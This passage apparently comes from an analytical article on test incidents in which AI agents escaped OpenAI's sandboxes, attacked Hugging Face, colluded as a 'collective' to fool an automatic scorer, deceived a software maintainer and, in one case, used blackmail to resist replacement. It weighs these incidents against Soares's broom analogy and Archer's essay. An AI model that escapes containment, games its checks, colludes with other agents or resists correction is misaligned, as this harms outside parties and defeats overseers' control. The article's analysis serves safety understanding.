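Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also documented ten cases in which models took unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In one, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the project's maintainer. At least one of the OpenAI agents, by contrast, had refused to manipulate a human.

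The Decoder adds that METR has described dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Given these numbers, the problem is unlikely to come from one company's training or one faulty test. The numbers don't show how common it is, because companies run an enormous number of agents and can report only the incidents they notice. The best-documented case also comes from a hacking test in which the developers had turned safeguards off and asked for behaviour they would normally forbid.

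### Were the tests simply careless?

Much of the evidence from OpenAI supports this reading. The company gave agents impossible tasks, left its monitors off and restarted the tests after agents had taken over part of its systems. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The same model can therefore be much safer in one setting than in another, and users of the public product face a much smaller risk than the attack might suggest.

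But a careless set-up mostly explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, and only partly why they did. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Developers also run such tests to find out what a model will do, so they can't assume that it will behave well. If a test is safe only when the model behaves well, developers will discover bad behaviour only through the harm it causes.

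The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring for a company that runs many agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent attacks an outside system once in 100 runs without the extra protection and once in 10,000 with it. A company that runs the agent a million times can still expect about 100 attacks.

### Genies and plots

Schneier and Raghavan compare AI agents to genies, which grant a wish exactly as it is worded. They propose a measure of how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, called the genie coefficient. This would be useful because many tests check only whether an agent finished its task. ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, had this weakness because it would have passed any agent that submitted the right flag, however the agent got it. But someone has to decide what the person meant, which is easy when an agent cancels strangers' gym bookings and much harder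 when it spends more than its user expected on a reasonable purchase.

The comparison to a genie fits the gym booking well, because the user's words didn't rule out what the agent did. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. A genie grants a wish exactly as worded, but these agents went outside their task, which they knew covered only the test program. They also didn't complete the task, because they never found the general way to fool the scorer that they were looking for.

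Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an October essay written with Nobel Suhendra, goes further and denies that these incidents involve rogue AI at all. Archer finds the idea of rogue AI contradictory because it imagines a machine that has general intelligence but can't see when carrying out an order literally has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense. Archer considers this ability part of general intelligence and thinks language models lack it. Archer calls them "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and cannot question it. On this view, the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence.

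This fits some of what happened. The agents worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist, when a person might have wondered much sooner whether it was real. Many also treated a "GO" from another agent as if it carried authority, as a character in a story might.

The contradiction, however, depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it includes the ability to question one's plans, a system without that ability isn't generally intelligent, but it may still be very good at breaking into computers. Hugging Face would have been no better off if its attacker had not met that definition. Archer accepts that the systems pose risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether "rogue" is the right word for them.

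Some of the agents also seem to have done what Archer thinks they can't. One remarked that the group had drifted from its original task, and others considered the attack and declined to join. Archer could answer that they were only continuing a different plot, about a character with scruples, but no transcript could count against that answer because it would apply to anything a language model might write.

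Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what it was trying to control, as with the company that handed its refunds to an agent. OpenAI could switch its agents off at any time, and it stopped the tests quickly once it decided to. But it failed to keep the agents inside their sandboxes or away from other people's computers, and it could not undo the copying of private data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that loss of control is now possible. If control means being able to stop a system soon enough to make a difference, OpenAI had already lost control of the agents' effects on Hugging Face for several days.

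### How well does the broom fit?

The agents treated the flag much as the broom treats the cauldron. They had what they needed, saw some chance that it would not count, and went to extreme lengths to remove the doubt. They gave little weight to the harm to Hugging Face, and the broom's score gives none to a wet floor. But the agents had a more ordinary reason to keep trying, because they thought they would probably fail, whereas Soares's broom fetches another bucket when it is already 99.9 per cent sure of success.

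The incidents offer much less support for Soares's prediction about the off switch. The agents worked hard to tamper with records, but Greenblatt reports that they were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some even ended their own runs on purpose to find out how the scorer would react and pass the information on. The best-known case of a model apparently resisting its replacement, in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail, comes from a test with an invented company. A broom that had given up on filling its cauldron would have no reason to protect its off switch either, so these cases don't refute Soares's prediction, which remains largely untested in real use.

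Other behaviour doesn't fit the comparison with the broom. Each agent had its own task, and an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to risk it for the others. Yet agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their runs. Recruiters pressed agents to help the "collective", looking for ones that had little to lose because they were low on budget or had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Even these agents had nothing to gain by helping.

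OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training models to work in teams. It also found that one training run had increasingly rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them. These findings fit Soares's comparison with natural selection better than his comparison with the broom, because nobody designed a score to reward the agents for helping one another cheat. They seem to have picked up several tendencies that were rewarded in training, including persistence, cooperation and looking for shortcuts, and these combined badly when the task was impossible.

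OpenAI is now trying to change what training rewards by giving models credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Soares's arithmetic shows why this should help. If giving up scores 0, an agent does better by continuing, however small its chance of success. Raising that score to 0.5 means that an agent trying to maximise its score will stop whenever its chance of success is below 50 per cent.

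The agent will then also give up on difficult tasks that it had a 40 per cent chance of solving, including many that developers would like it to attempt. Developers could avoid this by giving credit for giving up only when a task is impossible, but someone would have to know which tasks those are, and ExploitGym was built without that knowledge.
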